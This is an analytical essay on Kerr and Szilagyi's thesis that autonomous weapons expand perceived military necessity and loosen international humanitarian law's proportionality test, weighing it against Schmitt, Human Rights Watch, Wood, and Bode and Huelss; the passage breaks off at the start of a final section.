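# Ian Kerr and Katie Szilagyi on killer robots and international humanitarian law

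## The authors, their texts and the rules of war they wrote about

Ian Kerr and Katie Szilagyi, Canadian scholars of law and technology, argued that autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action) would change the laws of war even if the weapons complied with them. They said that once an armed force has such weapons, more uses of force seem militarily necessary, and the legal test that limits harm to civilians also shifts.

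International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, regardless of who started it. In *Evitable Conflicts, Inevitable Technologies?*, Kerr and Szilagyi (2018) call autonomous weapons "a force multiplier of military necessity". In military usage, a force multiplier is anything that makes a given force more effective, such as better radios or night-vision equipment. Kerr and Szilagyi apply the term to law, meaning that autonomous weapons multiply the amount of force an army can justify.

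### The authors and their three texts

Kerr joined the University of Ottawa's law faculty in 2000 and became Canada Research Chair in Ethics, Law and Technology a year later. He held posts in law, medicine, philosophy and information studies at the same time. Announcing his death on 27 August 2019, the University of Ottawa (2019) recalled that he had urged governments at the United Nations to ban killer robots worldwide and had persuaded leading computer scientists to back the cause.

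Szilagyi trained as an engineer before she turned to law. According to *Katie Szilagyi*, a University of Ottawa notice about her later appointment, she began research under Kerr as a first-year law student in 2009 and received her law degree in 2012, the year of their first paper on killer robots. She then clerked at Canada's Federal Court of Appeal, practised commercial litigation in Toronto and returned to Ottawa for a doctorate. The University of Manitoba, where she has taught since 2021, describes her 2022 thesis as an argument that artificial intelligence weakens the rule of law by moving power from legal decision-makers to machines.

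The argument about necessity first appeared in Miami in April 2012, at the first meeting of We Robot, a conference on robotics and law. The programme, the University of Miami School of Law's *We Robot 2012* (2012), lists the paper on a military robotics panel on 22 April under the title "Asleep at the Switch?". Its subtitle already described "lethal autonomous robots" as a force multiplier of military necessity. Other speakers on the panel discussed criminal responsibility for what such robots do and the "dehumanization" of IHL. The panel took place seven months before Human Rights Watch called for a ban in *Losing Humanity* (2012).

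Two published versions followed, an article and a book chapter, and their printed dates probably give the wrong order. The article appeared in the February 2018 issue of *Law, Culture and the Humanities*, as part of a symposium on science fiction and international law. Its publisher, SAGE, includes a two-digit year in each article's identifier, and the 13 in this one is consistent with an online release in 2013 but doesn't prove it. *Keep Killer Robots Fictional*, an editorial for the *Ottawa Citizen* (Kerr, 2014), also has a sentence about "skewing the proportionality metric" that is almost word for word the one in the article's abstract. The article therefore most likely existed well before the chapter, which came out in 2016 in Edward Elgar's *Robot Law*, a collection that Kerr edited with Ryan Calo and Michael Froomkin. By then, "killer robots" had replaced the "lethal autonomous robots"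 of the conference title.

Kerr and Szilagyi defend the same thesis in both versions but argue against different things. In the article, they argue against technological neutrality, the view that the law can apply the same general tests to any technology because technology carries no values of its own. They answer that technologies have an "embedded ideology", drawing on science fiction and on science and technology studies, the study of how machines and societies shape each other. In this version they also use the term "normative pull" for the way a new capability shifts what people think necessary. They wrote the article in response to engineering projects to build law-abiding military robots.

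Kerr and Szilagyi (2016), in *Asleep at the Switch?*, begin instead by surveying the robotic warfare of the day and the military advantages of autonomy. They reject the assumption that such weapons are bound to come, and call their adoption "evitable", meaning avoidable. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist and critic of these weapons, also used the word in a title, as an allusion to Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict", and an article on robots and science fiction called "Evitable Conflicts" very likely alludes to it too. Kerr and Szilagyi warn of catastrophic consequences if robots get full autonomy to fire in complicated situations that depend on context. The chapter keeps the doubt about neutrality and the claim about necessity, but puts more weight on the choice that governments still have.

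### What the rules require

The main written source for the rules is the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, usually called Additional Protocol I. The United States never joined it. Michael Schmitt, then head of the international law department at the US Naval War College, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) that most of the rules below bind the United States anyway, as customary law. Schmitt is also a party to the dispute described below.

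**Distinction**, which Kerr and Szilagyi call discrimination, comes from Article 48. The parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Human Rights Watch gives the example of two children playing with toy guns near a soldier while their frightened mother runs after them, shouting. The soldier has to recognize that none of them is a fighter. Such judgments are a common difficulty in many recent wars, because insurgents wear no uniform and an army can identify them only by what they do.

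**Proportionality**, in Article 51(5)(b), applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Suppose a commander expects a strike on an enemy command post to kill five civilians. Schmitt points out that destroying the post brings a greater advantage early in the war than when the enemy is already in disarray, so the same strike might be lawful in the first month and unlawful in the last. The test depends on what the commander reasonably expected before the attack. If that was five deaths and fifteen people died, the attack was still lawful provided that five was not excessive.

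Article 57 adds a duty of precaution. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, call off an attack that turns out to be disproportionate, and choose the means and target that least endanger civilians. If cutting a transmission line would disable the enemy's communications just as effectively as bombing an electrical substation, with less danger to civilians, the attacker must cut the line.

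**Military necessity** is harder to define, because no single article sets it out. It allows only force that is needed for a legitimate military purpose and that no other rule forbids. Human Rights Watch imagines a robot sentry that shoots an intruder once, and the intruder falls. If the wound has put that person out of the fight, a second shot is unnecessary and therefore unlawful, but the robot would have to distinguish a serious wound from a light one or a pretence.

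Lawyers disagree about whether military necessity is a separate rule. Human Rights Watch treats it as one that a weapon can break. Schmitt calls this a mistake. He argues that necessity is a principle underlying all of IHL, and that a separate requirement would add nothing because the other rules already demand some military advantage from every attack. The disagreement matters for Kerr and Szilagyi because their thesis is about necessity, while the proportionality test in Article 51(5)(b) refers to "advantage", so it takes a further step to get from wider necessity to a looser proportionality test.

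Article 36 applies earlier, before a weapon reaches the field. A state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether IHL would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. According to Human Rights Watch, American military lawyers reportedly saw no need to review the Predator drone when the air force first armed it, because the drone (as a surveillance aircraft) and its Hellfire missile had already passed separate reviews. Schmitt replies that present US policy is to review whole systems and any significant modification of them. He also explains that reviews examine a weapon only in its normal expected use and generally leave out proportionality, because that depends on the circumstances of each attack. They would be even less likely to cover a gradual change in what commanders regard as necessary.

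### Humans in, on and out of the loop

Human Rights Watch sorts robotic weapons by the human's place in the "loop", the sequence of decisions that ends in an attack.

- With a human *in* the loop, the weapon fires only on a human command. The armed drones of 2012 worked this way, with a pilot who might be half a world away.
- With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can select and attack targets by itself while an operator watches and can override it.
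- With a human *out of* the loop, the weapon does both without any human input.

The US Department of Defense calls these semi-autonomous, human-supervised autonomous and fully autonomous systems. This account follows the department's definition of an autonomous weapon, which covers the second and third kinds because both can act without further human input.

The middle category is hard to apply in practice. The C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, gives its operator about half a second to veto a shot, and few operators are willing to overrule the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. For this reason, Human Rights Watch counts a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is too limited to matter. Experts also classify the same machine differently. *Losing Humanity* describes Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts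 rockets, as an automatic system whose operator must give the command to fire, while Schmitt's article describes it as an autonomous system that a human supervises.

### The dispute over whether robots could comply

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known proposal for a law-abiding weapon, which he called an "ethical governor". Human Rights Watch describes the governor as software that must clear every attack in two steps. In the first step, it checks whether the attack would break a constraint drawn from IHL or from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may fire, and whether the robot's operational orders require the attack. The robot holds fire if the attack would break a constraint or is not required. Otherwise, the governor assesses proportionality in the second step. It assigns numbers to the chance of an effective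 strike and the possible damage to civilians, combines them with sensor data, and permits the shot if the attack "minimizes collateral damage in relation to the military necessity of the target".

Arkin expected robots with such a governor to follow IHL better than soldiers do. He reasoned that they could take in more information and process it faster, that they would not need to protect themselves, and that fear and anger would not impair their decisions. He also thought they could monitor the conduct of the humans fighting beside them. He conceded that it was too early to say whether any of this would work.

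The governor is a useful test case for Kerr and Szilagyi because military necessity is an input to its calculation. If the people who set that input came to regard more targets as necessary, the software could permit more destruction even while running without error.

Human Rights Watch, writing with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, thought that the governor would fail much sooner. Telling a fighter from a frightened civilian often requires reading intentions, and the organisation held that a machine without emotions could not do this. Proportionality, in its view, requires the judgement of a reasonable commander and cannot be reduced to an algorithm. It added three worries that have little to do with targeting: robots would feel no compassion, leaders who risked no troops would go to war more readily, and nobody could fairly be held responsible for a robot's crimes. It asked states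 for a treaty prohibiting the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Its report also quotes the scholar Krishnan, who feared that once such weapons were common, using them would become a military necessity. That fear is close to Kerr and Szilagyi's claim, but it takes up only one paragraph in fifty pages.

Schmitt replied within months. He objected mainly that Human Rights Watch had confused whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with whether someone has used it unlawfully. A rifle is a lawful weapon even though a soldier can murder a civilian with it. By the same reasoning, a robot that cannot tell civilians from soldiers could lawfully attack a tank formation in a desert with no civilians. Sending it into a city would be unlawful, and the person who sent it would be responsible.

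Schmitt also had less faith in human judgement. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, though the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. The law requires both people and machines to be reasonable, not perfect. On proportionality, Schmitt granted that machines were unlikely to make robust assessments of military advantage in the near future. But humans could set a cautious ceiling in advance, such as the maximum civilian harm allowed for destroying one tank, and let the system raise it if it found a concentration of tanks.

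Schmitt's strongest point rests on Article 57. If a commander has another weapon that would achieve the same objective with less harm to civilians and no serious risk to its operator, the law already forbids using the robot. And if the robot would do less harm to civilians, a ban would leave them worse off. This bears on the thesis about necessity because it means a new weapon can narrow what the law allows as well as widen it. But Schmitt's comparison takes the military objective as given. Kerr and Szilagyi were asking whether the weapon changes which objectives seem worth pursuing by force, and his article offers little on that question.

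### Kerr's three abilities, and the weapons of today

Kerr sided with Human Rights Watch on whether robots could comply with the rules of armed conflict. In the 2014 editorial, he named three abilities a robot would need to satisfy those rules. It would have to discriminate between combatants and non-combatants in the moment of conflict, morally assess every possible conflict to justify a particular use of force as proportional, and understand military operations well enough to decide whether force on a given occasion is a military necessity. He wrote that these demands "vastly exceed what robots are capable of today and in the foreseeable future", and that killer robots therefore belonged to science fiction.

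The second demand is stricter than the law requires. No human commander can assess every possible conflict, and if Schmitt is right about reasonableness, a machine doesn't have to either. Kerr also argued that even a robot with all three abilities would be a bad idea, because letting a machine decide on life and death crosses a moral line, because armies that don't have to risk soldiers will fight more often, and because having the weapon available increases perceived military needs. He ended with demands on the Canadian government, the first of which was a national moratorium.

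His verdict on the technology reflects the time when he wrote. The Signal's *Terminators* (2025) dates the first known use of an autonomous weapon to hunt people to March 2020, when Libyan government forces sent out Turkish Kargu-2 drones that, according to a UN report, needed no data link to an operator to attack. Armed forces have since used autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Burkina Faso, Ethiopia and Gaza. The French business school SKEMA's *Can The Terminator follow the laws of war?* (2025) describes machines that identify and attack targets without a human pulling the trigger as "no longer fiction", and treats their ability to apply IHL as an open question. An attack without a link to an operator shows that a drone can find something to hit, but not that it can recognise a civilian or weigh a civilian's life against a military gain.

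## Why a weapon that exists comes to seem necessary

The first half of Kerr and Szilagyi's argument leads from a new weapon, even a law-abiding one, to a wider sense of what is necessary:

1. IHL applies the same general tests (distinction, proportionality, military necessity) to every weapon.
2. What passes those tests depends partly on what armed forces are able to do.
3. A new technology widens what armed forces are able to do.
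4. So it also widens what commanders and lawyers perceive as necessary.

The abstracts of the article and the chapter contain premises 1, 3 and 4. Premise 2 is needed to connect them, and it's plausible. A commander can't regard a strike as necessary if no available weapon could carry it out, and the duty of precaution in Article 57 refers to what is "feasible", which depends on the equipment available.

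How much the argument proves depends on how one reads premise 4. In the chapter, Kerr and Szilagyi write about what "can prospectively be perceived of as 'necessary'". On a weak reading, a new weapon only adds to the attacks that somebody could call necessary. That is hard to deny, but commanders might still reject every added attack as unnecessary. On a strong reading, commanders will come to see more attacks as necessary. The argument needs the strong reading, but premises 1 to 3 don't establish it. The argument therefore relies on "normative pull" to move people from "we can" to "we must".

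### Neutral tests and normative pull

Technological neutrality is appealing because diplomats can't negotiate a treaty for every invention. Instead, they agree on general tests and leave lawyers to apply them. *Out of the loop*, a law article on autonomous weapons, takes this approach. It describes the law of armed conflict as a balance between a state's interest in fighting effectively and its interest in limiting harm, and concludes that the question for lawyers is whether the new weapons comply with that law.

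Kerr and Szilagyi answer that IHL only "purports" to be neutral and permits "a deterministic mode of thinking". Technological determinism is the belief that technology develops along its own path and that people can only adapt to it. A lawyer who takes the weapon as given, and asks only whether a particular use complies with IHL, does not ask whether anyone should have the weapon at all.

The phrase "embedded ideology" reflects a view from science and technology studies that machines have priorities and assumptions built into them, and that using a machine changes how people see a situation. An essay on the website E-International Relations gives the standard example of obstetric ultrasound. Because ultrasound can detect serious congenital defects, it turns the fetus into a possible patient, and parents face a decision that earlier parents never had to make.

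Suppose an army has too few soldiers to watch a mountain road at night, so it lets the traffic pass. Then it buys armed drones that can circle for hours and attack by themselves. Every vehicle on the road is now a possible target. The rules are the same and the traffic is no more dangerous, but letting a vehicle through has become a choice that an officer may have to justify. On the strong reading of premise 4, enough changes like this add up to a new standard of necessity.

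The ultrasound example also limits the claim, because in the essay's account technologies inform people's decisions but don't determine them. Whether soldiers and governments do give way to a technology's influence is an empirical question, and armed drones offer some evidence. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, the political scientists Bode and Huelss (2022) write that access to drones appears to have made targeted killing seem "acceptable" to some states, a significant departure from earlier understandings that required no change to any treaty. They are right to hedge with "appears", because the American drone campaign began after the attacks of September 2001. A new weapon and a new sense of threat arrived together, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

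A new capability can also shrink the range of killings that are necessary. *Disruptive Technology and the Future of International Law* points out that robots could make it feasible to capture enemies whom soldiers would otherwise kill. Sending a robot to make an arrest risks only money, and where capture endangers nobody, the justification for killing largely disappears. Kerr and Szilagyi's "corresponding expansion" is therefore best read as a claim about what armies tend to do with a new weapon, which needs evidence about how armies behave.

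### Asimov's obedient robots

In his editorial, Kerr presented science fiction as a source of trust in these machines. He traced the hope for robot soldiers back to Aristotle, who imagined handing society's undesirable jobs to automatons. Asimov then made the idea reassuring by suggesting that if manufacturers programmed every robot to obey, people could get over what he called the "Frankenstein Complex", the fear that an artificial man would turn on its maker. Kerr saw the same vision behind the modern claim that engineers can program the rules of war into a weapon.

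Kerr thought this reassurance addressed the wrong fear. He was worried about "the voluntary relinquishment of human control to machines" and the dependence that follows from it, not about an uprising. He thought evidence about safety might one day settle whether drivers should give up the steering wheel to self-driving cars, but not whether people should hand over decisions about killing to weapons.

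Kerr was working on relinquishment more generally at the time. He and Millar presented *Delegation, Relinquishment and Responsibility* (Kerr and Millar 2012) at the Miami conference where he and Szilagyi presented their first paper. Kerr and Millar asked what role would be left for human experts once machines could do their work. They began with Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict".

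That story suits Kerr's point well. In it, vast computers called the Machines run the world economy and quietly sideline the people who oppose them, for the good of humanity. People lose any say in their own future without a revolt, because the Machines serve them so well. At the end, a robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, reflects that conflicts have become evitable and that only the Machines are inevitable. The title "Evitable Conflicts, Inevitable Technologies?" seems to turn her remark into a question.

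Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, applied Asimov's word to the weapons themselves. He thought confusion about what robots can do was a major obstacle to a ban. He blamed science fiction for part of it, but he thought the language of military researchers was the greater danger. He borrowed a term for this language, "wishful mnemonics", from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who used it for the habit of giving software a name, such as "UNDERSTAND", that describes what its author hopes it will do.

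Sharkey's main example was Arkin's claim that robots could be more "humane" than soldiers. He compared it with the case of a care-home owner who saves money by letting elderly residents get dangerously cold, until the law forces the owner to fit a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical, because the people who required it made the moral decision. Similarly, people can use a robot humanely or inhumanely, but the robot itself has no humanity.

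Sharkey and Kerr both wanted a ban, but better technology would affect their arguments differently. If trust in military robots rests on a confusion, clearing it up weakens the case for building them, but better robots would weaken Sharkey's objection. Kerr and Szilagyi's argument doesn't depend on confusion. A robot that did everything its makers promised would probably seem even more necessary, because commanders would have good reason to rely on it more often.

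### Can the weapons be avoidable if the pull is real?

Kerr and Szilagyi's claim that technology changes norms seems to be in tension with their insistence that people remain free to refuse it. They can avoid a contradiction because, according to the article's abstract, the sense of what is necessary expands "once the technology is adopted". Governments still have a choice before then. The two claims then support each other, since the more adoption changes what seems necessary, the more important it is to decide beforehand.

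This works best if adoption is a single event with a clear date, and often it isn't. The American Aegis air defence system, one of the examples in Bode and Huelss, has four modes. In the most restrictive, a human operator controls decisions about lethal force. In the least restrictive, the system assumes that its operators are incapacitated and can fire defensively by itself. A navy that buys Aegis for the most restrictive mode also gets the least restrictive one, so it might acquire an autonomous weapon without ever deciding to adopt one.

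Bode and Huelss expect that once one state has introduced autonomous features, their perceived advantages will put pressure on others to follow. A government that has adopted nothing is formally free to refuse, but it already feels some of that pressure. They also think that norms start to form while a weapon is still being developed and tested. So states probably have less time to choose freely than one would infer from the phrase "once the technology is adopted", though they still have some.

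The same disagreement appears in the United Nations talks on these weapons in Geneva. Bode and Huelss describe one camp that treats deployment as bound to happen and wants policymakers to make the best of it, and another that stresses how much choice governments have. They side with the second and quote the legal scholar Maya Brehm: "Inevitability is purposefully constructed by human agents." If Brehm is right, officials who call the weapons inevitable help bring about their deployment.

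### Submarines and blinding lasers

Submarine warfare provides something close to a test of premise 4. By long custom, a warship that caught an enemy merchant vessel had to stop and search it, and could sink it only after bringing the people on board to safety. A submarine could hardly do this, because it was vulnerable on the surface and had no room for another ship's crew. According to an essay on E-International Relations, states never banned submarines pre-emptively, and rules came later. In the London Protocol of 1936, the naval powers declared that submarines must follow the same rules as surface ships, a very clear case of technological neutrality.

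The protocol remained law, but it failed in practice within a few years. Germany and the United States both sank merchant ships without warning during the Second World War. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the protocol, but it did not base his sentence on those breaches, in view of British and American conduct. The E-International Relations essay concludes that the balance between chivalry, necessity and humanity shifts with what technology and culture make possible. Bell (2025), in a paper for the US Army War College, lists unrestricted submarine warfare, landmines and "signature" drone strikes among the precedents for new weapons eroding legal principles.

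The case fits Kerr and Szilagyi's argument closely, but it can't show that the submarine alone changed the norm. Britain and Japan were island nations that depended on shipping, so their enemies had strong reasons to attack it by any means they had.

In 1995 states agreed on a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that prohibits lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Bode and Huelss compare four twentieth-century weapons and find that states regulated submarines, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons only after using them in war, but banned blinding lasers before they were fully operational. So a weapon can be feasible without becoming necessary. The protocol is also an exception to premise 1, because it prohibits one technology whatever the military advantage, even though IHL's general tests are neutral.

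The ban on blinding lasers helps Kerr and Szilagyi's case for refusal more than it hurts their argument about necessity. Autonomy would be harder to ban, though, because the laser protocol covers one kind of device with one cruel effect, while engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon. Bode and Huelss find it on platforms at sea, in the air and on land, from simple ones to very complex ones. The history of landmines is also encouraging, because it shows that a weapon can lose its acceptance even after long use. Armies laid mines for decades before many states renounced them in 1997.

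### How practice has changed human control

Bode and Huelss have done the most sustained research on whether autonomous features shift norms. They set out the idea in a 2018 journal article, *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, and developed it in their 2022 book. They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour and distinguish two kinds. Fundamental norms, such as those in IHL, concern what is morally right, and states debate them in public. Procedural norms concern what works well inside an organization, and they grow out of routine. Bode and Huelss worry that an armed force will come to regard what it finds efficient as legitimate, without any debate, a process they call "silent norm-making".

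Military secrecy makes this difficult to study. Ruigrok (2026), in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, describes the methods Bode's team used in AutoNorms, a European Research Council-funded project on China, Japan, Russia and the United States. The researchers observed UN meetings, talked privately with diplomats and experts, and read manufacturers' brochures and press releases. They also compared military systems with better-documented civilian products that use similar technology.

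Air defence is their main case. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, cites an estimate that 89 states operate such systems. Engineers began automating them in the 1960s because navies feared that human crews would be too slow to stop low-flying anti-ship missiles. Bode and her colleagues examined five failures: three civilian airliners shot down in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and two friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In each type of system, a human was still in or on the loop. But the operators had little to do until they suddenly had to act, they could not fully follow what the system was doing, and they often had only a couple of seconds to decide. Bode concludes that states that chose this design appear to have accepted a reduced human role in specific decisions to use force.

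The evidence from loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and then fly into it and explode, is less certain. At least 15 armed forces have them. STM, which makes one called the Kargu-2, disputes the UN report on the drone's attacks in Libya and says, according to Bode, that an operator carries out every mission. Before the report came out, STM had advertised the drone as having "both autonomous and manual modes". Outsiders can't easily tell how much human control there is, so it is also hard to know what standard of control the users have come to accept.

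There is good evidence of how human control weakens, but less of how often it does. The researchers studied air defence largely through accidents, partly because, as Bode told Ruigrok, accidents led more people to speak up and produced more reports. What armed forces do can also differ from what they think appropriate. A navy might accept a two-second decision as a regrettable risk without regarding it as the right standard.

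Bode and Huelss report that some governments at the UN talks on autonomous weapons want to discuss only "fully autonomous" weapons and present older systems with autonomous features as acceptable. Decades of use have evidently made those older systems seem normal to these governments.

All of this concerns human control rather than military necessity, the subject of Kerr and Szilagyi's thesis. The origin of automated air defence comes closest to connecting the two. Navies automated because they came to believe that human reactions were too slow to counter a new missile, so one technology made another seem necessary. But they saw a need for faster defence, and it doesn't follow that commanders came to see more attacks as justified.

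Bode rejects inevitability as firmly as Kerr did. She told Ruigrok that policymakers and designers "make choices about technologies", and that those choices have deep normative consequences. She has described how routine can lower the standard of human control, and in her recent work she tries to raise it through better routines. *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Nadibaidze and Bode 2026), with Huelss on the research team, offers a toolkit of best practices for the policymakers, developers and users of military AI. Bode still hopes for a binding treaty, but expects that even with one, defence ministries and manufacturers would have to build human control into their own training, doctrine and industry standards.

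## How wider necessity could permit more civilian harm

A wider sense of necessity harms no civilians until armies act on it. Kerr and Szilagyi connect the two through the proportionality test. Continuing the numbering from the first half, the argument runs:

5. Commanders who come to see more uses of force as necessary also see more military advantage in them.
6. The greater the advantage, the more civilian harm proportionality allows.
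7. So autonomous weapons increase the civilian harm that IHL permits, even if the weapons comply with it.

Step 6 is uncontroversial. Schmitt, who opposes a ban, agrees with it in *Out of the loop*, which he wrote with his Naval War College colleague Jeffrey Thurnher. Step 7 is Kerr and Szilagyi's conclusion. In the article's abstract, they write that even law-abiding robots would multiply military necessity, "thus skewing the proportionality metric". That inference depends on something like step 5, which is the weakest part of the argument because an army's need can grow without an attack offering it any more advantage. For example, a losing army's urgent need for a victory doesn't make destroying one empty truck any more useful.

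### More attacks or a looser test

"Skewing the metric" could mean that autonomous weapons might lead to more attacks, each of which passes the same test as before. It could also mean that the test itself might loosen, so that commanders accept civilian deaths they would once have called excessive.

A hypothetical example, with figures that are not Kerr and Szilagyi's, shows the difference between the two. An army with crewed aircraft makes 5 attacks a day and expects each to kill 2 civilians, the most its commanders accept for targets of this kind. The army then buys autonomous weapons.

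| | Attacks per day | Expected civilian deaths per attack | Most deaths accepted per attack | Expected civilian deaths per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | 5 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Autonomous weapons, more attacks | 100 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| Autonomous weapons, looser test | 5 | 3 | 3 | 15 |

In the second row, the harm per attack halves, but the daily harm rises from 10 to 100. Halving the harm per attack reduces the total only if the army makes fewer than 10 attacks a day. Every attack passes the old test, so the example supports only the claim about more attacks. The test itself loosens only if the limit in the fourth column rises for targets of the same value, as in the third row, and that can happen without any extra attacks.

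Kerr and Szilagyi's words fit a looser test better than they fit an increase in lawful attacks. A skewed metric gives a different answer to the same question, and in another abstract of the article they write that robots amplify "the amount of permissible destructive force in carrying out an operation". "Permissible" refers to what the law allows, however often armies use that permission. But an operation can include many attacks, and one with 100 lawful attacks contains more permissible force than one with 5, so their words could describe an increase in attacks. Their mechanism also explains that increase much more easily than it explains a looser test.

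The two are harder to separate in practice than in the table. An army that can make only 5 attacks a day presumably chooses its best targets, so the other 95 are worth less. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that destroying a tank far from the front brings less advantage than destroying one that is firing on friendly troops. Commanders who apply the test honestly should therefore accept fewer deaths for most of the extra targets. If the limit stays at 2 while the targets become less valuable, the test has already become looser.

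Wider necessity could easily permit more civilian harm when a machine works from limits set in advance. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that valuing an enemy tank at one civilian life would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. If at some point destroying a tank didn't justify even one civilian death, they say, the commander would not use a system whose limit nobody could adjust. Civilians' protection then depends on the commander's willingness to leave an available weapon unused, and Kerr and Szilagyi expect "normative pull" to weaken that willingness.

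### Where the test has room to move

The proportionality rule is worded loosely enough that its meaning could change over time. Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledge that the law has no accepted definition of "excessive", and they quote the Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I, which gives commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgment". The standard is what a reasonable commander would do. Commanders presumably learn what is reasonable partly from each other, so a habit that spread through the profession could shift the standard without anyone appearing to break it.

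Some commentators count the safety of the attacker's own forces as part of the military advantage, which could permit more civilian harm. Schmitt and Thurnher disagree and consider it under precautions instead, but they note that counting it as advantage could lead to greater use of autonomous weapons. They also say it is unsettled whether the survival of the attacking weapon system itself counts.

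Suppose that protecting a robot counts as a military advantage. An army sends an expensive robot into a town, and a gunman threatens the robot but no soldier. Protecting the robot could then justify some civilian deaths, and the army didn't have this advantage before it owned the robot. This would be a real case of step 5, in which the technology creates the advantage that goes into the proportionality test. It depends on a legal view that Schmitt and Thurnher describe as the less accepted one.

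### Necessity cannot excuse a forbidden attack

Schmitt and Thurnher would reject the argument at an earlier step, its appeal to necessity. They think, as Schmitt does in his reply to Human Rights Watch, that the specific rules already account for military necessity, which leaves the principle "little or no independent valence" in judging these weapons. The idea that necessity operates within the law goes back at least to the Lieber Code, which the US government issued to its armies in 1863. The code defined military necessity as measures that are indispensable for securing the ends of the war and lawful under the "laws and usages of war".

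The opposite view is *Kriegsraison*, the doctrine that an army may set aside the laws of war if it must do so to win. In *The Problem with Killer Robots* (2020), the philosopher Nathan Wood recalls that the Nuremberg trials expressly repudiated it. In the case against Field Marshal Leeb and other German commanders, the tribunal held that necessity does not permit everything that would help to win a war. So bombing a market would still be illegal even if every officer in an army came to believe it was necessary.

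This objection defeats a crude version of the thesis, in which perceived necessity makes forbidden attacks lawful. Kerr and Szilagyi can reply that they don't need it. The ban on aiming at civilians is absolute, but the limits on harming them incidentally depend on judgments about what is "excessive" and what precautions are "feasible". Schmitt and Thurnher themselves find "a fair degree of elasticity" in the duty to choose the least harmful weapon. A commander who overrates the need for a strike can also overrate its military advantage, without invoking *Kriegsraison*. That would still be a misjudgment under existing law unless other reasonable commanders had come to share it.

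### Wood's robots that need not kill

Wood reverses the argument about necessity. He grants advocates of autonomous weapons their claims that robots will aim better than soldiers, process information faster and take risks that nobody could ask of a human, because losing a machine matters far less than losing a life. He concludes that such robots would have little reason to kill anybody.

Wood reasons that an army wins a battle by inflicting casualties, and in military usage a casualty is anyone who can no longer fight, dead or alive. A robot that can move closer and wait for a clear shot could aim at the legs. Article 35(2) of Additional Protocol I prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 treats disabling enemy soldiers as enough for victory. Wood argues that if disabling works as well as killing, a robot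 built to kill breaks the law. Where killing really is necessary, the robot can request permission from a human.

The engineer John Canning imagined the gentlest version, a machine that takes an enemy's rifle, saws it in half, hands back the pieces and wishes him a nice day. Wood quotes this with approval.

Wood agrees with Kerr and Szilagyi that what is necessary depends on what an army can do, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. Both sides can be right, because Wood describes what the law would require of an army with excellent robots, while Kerr and Szilagyi predict what that army would come to believe is necessary. An army could own robots that could disarm people and still decide that it needed to shoot them.

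Wood's argument has limits. He concedes that if lethal robots fight better than non-lethal ones, necessity gives no reason to object to them, although states would first have to show that the difference is real and large enough. Lawyers also dispute whether IHL ever obliges an army to capture an enemy fighter it could kill. The article Wood relies on protects people on any side from needless suffering, but his argument is mostly about enemy combatants, so it has less bearing on how many civilians an army may harm.

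A Hellfire missile costs about $117,000 and a rifle round costs cents, so Wood suggests that small drones with light arms could be both less lethal and cheap enough to deploy in greater numbers. This point even supports Kerr and Szilagyi's argument, because greater numbers raise the daily total in the example above.

### One attack at a time

Another objection is that 100 deaths a day don't skew the proportionality test if each attack passes it. IHL applies the test to each attack, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) restates, and the wording of Article 51(5)(b) doesn't require adding up a day's deaths.

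This is a correct statement of the law, but it explains the problem more than it removes it. Until now, the number of pilots, aircraft and analysts has limited how many lawful attacks an army can make. Schmitt and Thurnher cite estimates that operating a single Predator drone takes at least 55 people, and they expect the United States to stop keeping a human in the loop partly to save personnel. The shortage of staff probably spared civilians, although IHL never required it. An army that no longer needs the staff loses that restraint even though the law has not changed.

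It is also uncertain what counts as one attack when a machine chooses the targets. In a later article, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), Wood argues that an autonomous weapon cannot attack anyone in the legal sense, because an attack is an act and only people act. In his view, the human attacks by deploying the weapon, and whatever follows is a process, like the flight of a shell.

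If so, proportionality may have to be judged across the whole deployment. Suppose someone sends a weapon against ten tanks, with a limit of one civilian death per tank. Nine of the tanks are in open fields, and the tenth is beside a house with six people in it. The strike on the tenth tank is disproportionate on its own, but it might be allowed as part of a deployment that could justify ten deaths. A strike that a pilot would have had to refuse may now go ahead, even though nobody's sense of necessity has changed.

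Schmitt and Thurnher could answer that the people who launch and program the system remain responsible, and must still call off a strike that turns out to be disproportionate. But they can call it off only if somebody notices in time, and *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that a military system may act where communications fail, or faster than a commander can intervene.

### Precision can tighten the rules and still widen the target list

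In his 2025 article, Wood defends autonomous weapons against the charge that they cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. Like Schmitt, he holds that distinction is mainly a rule about how people use weapons.

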